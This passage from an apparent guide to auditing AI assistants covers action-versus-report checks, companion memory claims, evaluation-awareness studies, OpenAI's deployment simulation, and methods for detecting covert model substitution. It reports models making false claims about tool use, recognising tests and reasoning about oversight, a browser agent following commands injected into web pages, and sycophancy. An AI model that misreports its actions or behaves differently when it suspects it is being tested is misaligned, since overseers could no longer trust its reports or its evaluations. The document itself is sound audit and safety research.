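The paper's best-known test is harder to interpret. The researchers asked four agents to search the web for the user's Social Security number and save it to a file. All four refused when the search tool was openly labelled. When the researchers disguised it as a tool for saving files, the agents built on Claude and Gemini used it without a warning, DeepSeek's asked for confirmation, and only GPT-4o's refused. But saving a user's own number at her request is reasonable, and the agents had no obvious way to know that the tool's label was false. None of the four companies' policies explicitly mentioned Social Security numbers. AudAgent blocked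 the number because its makers had added their own rule, so the test does not show that an agent broke its stated policy.

AudAgent also measures retention in a way that could mislead. It records the time between when an agent first receives a piece of data and when it uses that data again. If the agent reuses an address after three seconds, the measured retention is three seconds, even if the company's server keeps the address for years.

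### Checking actions against the agent's report

An auditor also needs to know whether the agent did what it claimed, and can't rely on the agent's description alone. GPT-5.1, for example, has a habit of using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this as a search.

A tester can check what an agent sends and does by giving it a task on accounts she controls. She first exports every message, calendar entry, contact, setting and order. She then runs the task, saves the agent's report, and exports everything again before touching the accounts herself. A second, unused set of accounts shows which changes happen anyway, such as incoming spam. It helps if she also controls the receiving accounts.

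Suppose she asks an assistant to move a dental appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and tell the clinic, whose mailbox she also controls. The table compares the assistant's invented report with the records.

| Agent's claim | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I moved the appointment to Thursday." | Calendar entry on Tuesday before, on Thursday after | Supported |
| "I e-mailed the clinic." | Nothing in her sent mail or the clinic's inbox | Contradicted |
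| "I changed nothing else." | A new contact and a new forwarding rule | Contradicted |
| "I read only the clinic's messages." | The mailbox does not log which messages an app opens | Unresolved |

A user who looked only at her calendar would think the task had gone well until she arrived on Thursday and discovered the missing e-mail.

Software can repeat such a test many times. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial assistants, researchers logged in to invented accounts by hand, and a program then ran the conversations. It used the websites because the APIs lacked long-term memory. The program confirmed that each message had appeared on the page before it recorded the exchange. Without that check, when a message failed to send, it would look as if the assistant had ignored its instructions.

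An agent can reveal private information without changing anything in the user's accounts, so comparing accounts does not catch every leak. *AgentTell* (2026) investigates whether browser agents that read something private on one website reveal it through their choices on another, even when the user has forbidden it. For example, an agent that has just seen a pregnancy test result might filter a clothing shop for maternity wear when the user asked only for a coat. The shop could then infer that the user is pregnant. A tester can look for such leaks by running the same task many times with each of two different secrets and checking whether the agent's clicks differ.

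AI browsers badly need such tests because they act with the user's own logins. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Perplexity's Comet proceeds on its own once a user starts it and has no documented third-party testing. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. A tester could put a harmless command on her own web page, such as "add a contact named Veltranox", and check for that contact afterwards.

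### A companion that never learned

Assistants also make claims about themselves that users can't check in their own accounts. An AI companion may tell a user that it remembers her, understands her, or has changed because of her. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) tested such claims on Lita, a companion they had built and run for a month with nine colleagues in Japan.

For each claim, they asked which part of the software would have to work for the claim to be true. They then checked the source code and the write logs, which recorded every entry Lita saved to memory, and marked the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

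Lita had one memory for facts about each user, one for patterns in the user's behaviour, and one for a story about how Lita was changing. The memory for facts worked, and all 253 entries survived. The other two were supposed to strengthen an entry whenever a similar one arrived. The software checked for similarity by splitting each text at its spaces and looking for three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which does not normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match in 586 attempts to save an entry.

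Lita's memory for users' behaviour had little room, so it discarded 296 of 402 entries, removing old ones as it filled. Lita lost the most entries about the most talkative user, keeping 12 of 61, and kept 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

| Claim or rating | Users' view | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% of the scale | Words about sound in 18.2% of the messages it started, and in 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
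| It remembered past talks | 67% of the scale | All 253 facts kept | Supported |
| It understood my interests | 50% of the scale | Entries never strengthened; 74% discarded | Mechanism contradicted, understanding unresolved |
| It changes through its conversations | One of nine agreed | The story never consolidated | Mechanism contradicted, change unresolved |

"Unresolved" is the right result for the last two, because Lita might have adapted to a user in some other way, for instance by using the entries that survived. Ikeda and Ishikawa tested one small system, and they couldn't compare a person's ratings with that person's logs because the questionnaire was anonymous.

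The fault was also hard to see, even with access to Lita's memory. In April, one author had checked statements about Lita against the contents of its memory, four months before the audit revealed that two of Lita's three memories had never worked as designed. Users could list what Lita remembered about them, but the list did not show how many entries the software had discarded. For a commercial companion, only the operator or someone with its logs and code can do this audit. An outsider can tell the companion a fact and ask about it weeks later, which tests recall but not whether the companion has come to understand anyone.

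### Blind spots of each method

| Method | Hidden by encryption | Hidden by processing on a server | Hidden when the model runs on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting proxy | Everything, if the app rejects the proxy's certificate | Storage, and any forwarding to other companies | Prompts and replies that never leave the device |
| Traffic volume | All content | The same | Almost everything |
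| AudAgent | Little, if it can read the agent's messages | Agents whose control software runs on the operator's server | What the model does between messages |
| Accounts before and after | Nothing | Reading and copying that leave no trace | The same |
| Logs and source code | Nothing, if the operator supplies readable logs | Whatever the operator did not log | Events the device never reported |

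Encryption is a bigger obstacle on phones and toys than in a browser. Many phone apps accept only certificates they already know, so they will not connect through a proxy, and an AI toy usually gives the tester no way to install a certificate. The tester then has to rely on the size and timing of the traffic, as Dubois and colleagues did. Those patterns can be informative. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) recorded the traffic from 150 prompts sent to each of several customised versions of ChatGPT, to identify an agent's behaviour from its traffic pattern. However, traffic patterns cannot show whether a toy's recording contained a child's name.

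A tester in the EU can learn something about server-side processing by asking the operator for a copy of the personal data it holds on her test account. If the proxy recorded "Veltranox" being sent to the server but the copy does not contain it, the operator has either deleted the word or left it out of the copy, and she can ask which.

If a company claims that its model runs on the device, an auditor can disconnect the device from the network and ask a question. A sensible answer shows that the device can work alone, but not that it always does. The auditor should then reconnect it and keep recording its network traffic for several days, because the app may have stored the conversation to upload later.

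## Checking whether tests predict behaviour in use

A covert tester and an operator's own test team both want to know how an assistant will treat ordinary users. Their results can mislead them if users write differently from testers, or if the model detects the test and answers more carefully. A tester might type, "A 58-year-old patient takes a beta blocker. May she stop? Answer yes or no." The woman in the earlier example complained that her pills made her tired and asked if she could stop taking them. A model could probably distinguish the tester's message from hers.

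Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, by asking the model whether it is being tested, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, and by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### Asking the model

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models the transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. The tests came from 13 benchmarks, and the real conversations came from public collections of chats and coding sessions. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the team used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set of up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. One of the questions was whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anybody.

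The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, mentioned at the start, would give about 0.97 on the same scale. The difference may come from the real conversations. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues found that six models mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time.

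The style of the replies also affects the result. All six models rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote a session explained 11% of the variation in ratings. A researcher who takes real conversations from one model and tests from another may therefore be measuring style as well as awareness.

Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit on awareness, because a direct question draws attention to clues that a model might ignore while it works. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

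### Remarks and activations

Examining activations requires access to the model's internals, so Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau used six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues. Each pair set the same task with two different framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences between the activations for the two framings to get a direction from "test" to "real use". A new prompt's probe score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction.

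Heidari and colleagues tried the probe on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. A model processes text in a series of layers, and in each of the six models the probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on the same scale as before. At some other layers it did no better than guessing, so reporting only the best layer overstates the probe's performance a little. WildChat and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the probe is unlikely to have picked up on those differences, because each of its 16 pairs held style and content constant. They also cite Devbunova's warning that a prompt's format can mislead such probes.

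The models rarely mentioned being in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 look for signs that the model was aware of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained none, and at most 0.2% contained an explicit remark. The probe scores barely predicted which replies would contain a remark. Their correlation with the remarks stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did as well or better. But remarks were so rare that, if each reply counts separately, even a perfect probe would have reached a correlation of only about 0.4 for the model that made the most.

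*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the other two measures on a single model, GPT-5.2. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, more broadly, for any mention of how someone would check its work. They separately asked GPT-5.2 to classify the same transcripts.

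| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers how its work is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

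A model that doesn't mention testing may therefore still be aware of it. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned testing in about one transcript in 80, but when asked, it recognised every transcript as a test. It was asked in a separate session and shown the whole transcript, so it may not have noticed every test while it was working. The true rate of awareness probably lies between these two figures.

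An outside tester knows even less, because operators usually hide the model's full reasoning.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still answer as it would in ordinary use. The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that doing so changes their behaviour.

Some of the evidence comes from several studies, cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the activations linked to awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. Williams and colleagues used a monitoring program to rate, from 0 to 100, how much GPT-5.2's reasoning about oversight influenced its decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real traffic. Much of that gap exists because the model seldom reasons about oversight in real traffic. The scores are also a program's estimates of why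 the model acted, not a comparison of its behaviour in tests and in use.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Two 2026 papers in Heidari and colleagues' reference list have titles that suggest different findings: *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

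Uncertainty about the effect has already led an outside evaluator to decline to assess a new model's alignment, according to an Anthropic report cited by Heidari and colleagues. The model's output so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator did not trust its own results.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An operator can avoid most signs of a test by using messages that real users wrote. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

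1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random and remove account details and other identifying information.
2. Pick one of the user's messages in each conversation, keep everything up to and including it, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. Then have another model, the grader, label each reply for every kind on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
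5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If the sample includes the conversation with the woman who asked about her pills, the operator can see how the new model would have answered her before releasing it to users.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to models in the GPT-5 series that reason before answering. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims about using a tool. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

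The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and users who had not let OpenAI train on their data. People with something sensitive to discuss may well use a temporary chat or opt out of training, so the forecasts could be least reliable for the most private conversations.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. Those prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and OpenAI uses them in its published safety reports.

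The percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got 7. The cases span three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and include only types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the difficult prompts in two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted no change.

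Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, predictions from the simulation were right 20 times and predictions from the difficult prompts were right 16 times.

A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but there was no evidence that it was better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and was closer in 8 of them. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts, as replies per 100,000.

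| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and calling it a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

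The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the old model would have missed. But it did not predict that replies encouraging emotional dependence would become two and a half times as common, which is one of the most important changes in the table for private use. OpenAI had no difficult prompts for emotional dependence or delusions, so the 92% figure includes neither.

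OpenAI reports that half of the forecasts across the releases were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast between 6.7 and 15 in 100,000. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the calculator trick.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with what it had actually done. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

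OpenAI publicly registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but the results above rest on a set it revised on 20 April. By then the model was in use, although the team had not yet looked at the outcomes. When it did, it found two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation beat the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing all of this, but an auditor should not describe the results as pure predictions made before release.

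The grader's mistakes also affect the comparison with real traffic. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, so a good match shows only that the forecast predicted the grader's count. If the grader misses half of the cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

### Rare events, long conversations and tools

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. Tests that deliberately provoke rare failures are therefore still necessary, even if the model recognises them as tests.

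Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The evidence for this is one case, examined with hindsight, in which the search found the calculator trick in a simulation of GPT-5.1. In April 2025 OpenAI was not checking for flattery before releases, so a simulation of the GPT-4o update would have helped only if this search had flagged flattery as a problem.

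The simulation covers a single reply. In a long conversation, the older model wrote every earlier answer, so the new model has no chance to draw the user gradually into a delusion or a romance. Moore and colleagues found such patterns building over many messages in donated logs. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. That may be true of the average rate for their 20 categories, but it is weak evidence about harm that develops over weeks.

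People may also use a new model differently. If it gains a voice mode or access to e-mail, the old conversations contain no requests that depend on those features.

Tools are the hardest part to simulate. When an assistant searches a mailbox, its next step depends on what it finds, and the mailbox will have changed by the time of the simulation. An operator would also be reckless to let an unreleased model send real e-mails as a test. OpenAI instead has another model invent the tool's response.

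The company tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A second model compared each simulated session with the real one and labelled one of them as real. At first, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the model that invented the responses could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. An operator of a consumer assistant would find this harder to copy, because it would need to keep a snapshot of each user's mailbox or calendar, which would create a new privacy problem.

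### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outsiders cannot see an operator's conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) rewrite the last reply in each. A grader counted instances of 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

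The WildChat rates roughly predicted the real ones, with a correlation of 0.65 and 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11. If the forecast was 10 in 100,000, the real rate would usually be between about 1 and 110 in 100,000. In a narrower comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Comparisons using WildChat also correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

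Chance causes some of this error. If an assistant gives unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 replies per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies should contain about four cases but could easily contain two or six.

Predictions based on WildChat are least accurate for tool use. Six of the 19 categories relate to assistants that carry out tasks, including false claims about tools and promises to work in the background. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little of this kind of work. Its conversations are also short. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

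An outsider repeating the exercise would face further difficulties. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with OpenAI's full set of safety systems, whereas an outsider would probably use the API and miss some of them. An outsider also couldn't see the model's reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Older versions of ChatGPT also wrote the earlier replies in every WildChat conversation, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model still affected how realistic a conversation looked after another model had rewritten its last nine messages.

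The method may still be useful for ranking models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates its own scenarios, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and found little change, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

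Agreement between the two rankings does not show that either predicts behaviour in use. Both may simply reflect which models are generally more careful.

### Reflection's comparison for Beam

Reflection, the developer of the open model Beam, has published a smaller comparison. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) compares how often Beam remarked on being tested during Reflection's safety tests with how often it did so in what the company calls deployment traffic. That traffic was a set of WildChat prompts, not conversations with Beam's own users.

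Beam made such remarks about as often in most of the safety tests as on the WildChat prompts. The exception was a set of attempts to get round its safeguards, where it sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do. Reflection plots these rates but doesn't give the figures, and it acknowledges that a lack of remarks is no evidence that a model is unaware. The comparison suggests that the tests were not blatantly artificial, but it does not show whether Beam misbehaved equally often in both settings.

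### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence that tests predict real use comes from developers. OpenAI chose the 20 categories, wrote the grader's instructions, ran the simulation and measured the outcome on traffic that outsiders cannot see. Li et al. and Heidari et al. work outside the companies whose models they tested, but they studied whether models recognise tests, not whether tests predict real use.

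An operator could make its forecasts easier to check by filing them with a regulator before release, along with the grader's instructions and the raw counts. After release, an independent team could review a random sample of real conversations by hand and compare the rate it finds with the forecast. In the EU, vetted researchers could try to obtain the necessary ChatGPT data under the Digital Services Act, if the regulator accepts that private chats are part of the service.

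## Confirming that the model tested is the model served

A forecast or a covert test describes one model with one set of instructions. If a user asking about her heart medicine gets a different model, a compressed copy of the tested one, or the same model with a rewritten system prompt, the result may not apply to her. An operator might make this switch to cope with heavy traffic or to save money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call it "model substitution" when a provider covertly serves something other than the model it advertises.

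Outsiders can look for signs that the model has been substituted using only the assistant's replies. The more reliable methods need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the operator's help or special hardware. None of these methods shows that the model behaves well. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users the same version of GPT-4o it had tested, and that version flattered them.

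### Comparing two sets of replies

Asking an assistant which model it is provides little evidence of which model is being served. When Cai and colleagues gave three models a system prompt claiming that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly far less often. Even without that prompt, models usually gave only a family name. They described their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.

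*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead uses statistical tests to compare the served model's replies with those of a trusted reference copy. The auditor can run that copy herself if the model's weights are public.

1. She sends 25 prompts, ten times each, to both the service and the reference copy, with the same settings. She limits each reply to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).
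2. She compares replies to the same prompt in pairs, and works out the share of positions at which each pair has the same token.
3. She calculates a distance by adding the average match among the service's replies to the average match among the reference's, then subtracting twice the average match between the two sets. If replies match at 40% of positions within each set and at 28% between the sets, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. For two copies of one model it should be close to zero.
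4. She shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, she concludes that the service and the reference differ.

In simulations, this test detected changes such as compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) at nine companies offering Llama models. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

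These figures describe services from 2024. A difference does not prove deception, because a company may have compressed the model or set it up wrongly. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

The same test can compare a product with an earlier version of itself, even if the weights are secret. A consumer group could save an app's replies in January and compare them with new ones in March. A changed system prompt would also affect the result, which is useful if the group wants to know when to repeat its safety tests.

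Compression is much harder to detect than a switch to an unrelated model. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish four models' text from that of their compressed copies, but the programs did no better than guessing, with about 50% accuracy. Benchmarks did not help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.84%. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

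### One reply in ten from a smaller model

An operator that replaces a model completely is easier to catch than one that sends 10% of requests to a smaller model. In the second case, an auditor who sends 29 independent requests has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9^29) of getting at least one answer from the smaller model, but she probably won't recognise it.

Suppose the auditor has a check that marks 30% of the smaller model's replies as strange, along with 2% of the real model's. In 29 requests to an honest service, she has a 44% chance of seeing at least one strange reply, so one such reply doesn't show that the service is dishonest. She has to compare the honest service's 2% rate of strange replies with the rate for a service that sends 10% of requests to the smaller model, which is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. To have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution with a 5% risk of a false alarm,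 she needs more than 400 requests.

Model equality testing performs badly when a provider substitutes another model for only some of the replies. When Cai and colleagues had a compressed copy of the model write 20% of the replies, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider by mistake.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for services that occasionally substitute another model. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and calculates how likely it would be to produce each of the service's replies. An honest operator's settings, such as higher randomness, tend to make the whole batch more or less likely. The test adjusts for this by finding the one randomness setting that best fits the batch. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely, since another model may have written them.

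The team set the limit by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven very surprising replies in 200. The table shows how often the test caught a service that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model.

| Claimed model and substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B and its predecessor, short replies | 19% | 33% | 62% |
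| The same pair, long replies | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| The same pair, long replies, predecessor run by its developer | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B and a cheaper relative, short replies | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B and a DeepSeek model, short replies | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows that some combinations of model and settings can be almost undetectable. Increasing the substitution rate to 25% raised detection in that case only to 7%, so more requests don't always solve the problem.

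Mei and colleagues held two older tests to the same standard, including model equality testing, which caught none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. Their own test wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. Mei and colleagues work for the company that developed the test, and nobody else appears to have repeated the results. The test also missed heavily compressed models when the replies were short. When an endpoint added its own system prompt and disclosed it, the test flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a flag does not show whether the model or only its instructions differ.

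This test needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by asking for numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The method records which facts a reference endpoint recalls reliably, then puts the same questions to the suspect service. Seven of the 28 reseller endpoints tested were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer, and most of those seven sold access to expensive Claude models. A companion app operator that buys from such a reseller could be wrong about which model its app uses.

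### Watching for changes in token probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the highest of these, which lets an auditor detect small changes that might never alter the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They repeat this and take averages to compare over time, because the values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed.

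In tests on small open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The team checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The team asked four providers about earlier changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nobody outside those companies can therefore say how many of the suspected changes were real, or whether a new model, different software or new hardware caused them.

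Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned these probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though it still accepted them on its own API. Chat apps normally show only text, so an auditor of a consumer assistant would need the operator to supply the probabilities. Even if the model behind the API stays the same, the app may use a different one.

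### Recomputing a reply

An auditor who has the weights and the full input can run the model again and check whether it could have produced a particular reply. Requiring an exact match would be too strict. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and processors may use different orders. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different replies. The auditor has to know how large these harmless differences can be.

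In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator stores the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer for every 32 tokens of a reply, encoded in 258 bytes. The auditor feeds the complete prompt and reply through her own copy of the model and compares her activations with the stored ones. This is much faster than writing the reply, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

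A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of digits. Rounding usually changes the digits slightly and leaves the exponent unchanged. When the provider and the auditor ran the same model on different hardware or software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. With a different model, at least 125 differed. Altering the system prompt changed at least 67, even when the only addition was a short instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues set their limit at 38 differing exponents.

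The test made no mistakes in these experiments, but the team chose the test's limits after examining the errors, so it may not do as well on other models. The team expects small changes to prompts or weights to be harder to detect. The method also cannot catch a provider that has a cheap model write the reply and then runs that reply through the advertised model to produce the right activations, because the stored data show only that the advertised model processed the text.

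Karvonen and colleagues address this with a shared seed. A seed is the starting value for the random numbers an assistant uses to choose its words, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. An auditor who knows the seed can predict nearly every token. In their tests, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the prediction.

When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how much higher her copy scored its own choice than the token the provider returned. If the gap is small, rounding probably caused the mismatch, but a large gap is suspicious. She averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range she found on trusted hardware. This method identified heavily compressed models almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler compression of the model's working memory.

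Differences between machines that run a model correctly can still hide small faults. When the team combined results from two kinds of Nvidia processor for one Qwen model, the standard measure no longer reliably detected a slightly raised randomness setting. It worked again when the auditor used the same kind of hardware as the provider.

Checking how a service chooses tokens can reveal mistakes as well as fraud. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, and that some responses to English prompts had contained Thai or Chinese characters. A check that only confirmed that the service used the right weights would have missed the bug, which the company took weeks to find.

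An auditor can recompute a random sample of replies instead of all of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, describes using TOPLOC with random spot checks. The owners of those computers did not know which results the project would check, and lost their reward if they were caught cheating. If a provider cheats on 100 replies and an auditor checks 5% of all replies at random, the chance that the auditor checks none of those 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

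If an assistant's weights are secret, the operator would have to give an auditor supervised access to them. The auditor would also need the system prompt, memory and retrieved text behind each reply, so checking a user's conversation would reveal what that user had told the assistant. Test accounts could limit this exposure, provided that the operator could not tell them from real ones.

### Attestation from secure hardware

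Secure hardware can identify the software on a server without anyone rerunning the conversation. When the server starts, a protected part of its processor hashes the software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called a remote attestation. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software before it sends anything.

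Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure mode slows Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. It reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one request at a time. They did not test the much larger models behind leading assistants, but the results suggest that speed is not the main obstacle to attestation. Operators have to choose to offer it and publish enough about their software for others to tell what the hash identifies.

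Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the best-known consumer example. It handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records every software release for these servers in an append-only public log, based on the same principle as the Merkle tree described earlier. The phone asks a server for its attestation, checks that the software is in the log, and encrypts the request so that only a server that passes can read it. If Apple secretly installed software that wasn't in the log, phones should refuse to use that server.

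Apple also publishes the software for inspection and lets researchers run it on a Mac with demonstration models. Researchers can look for code that would leak a user's request, but they can't use a demonstration model to learn how the production model would answer the woman's question.

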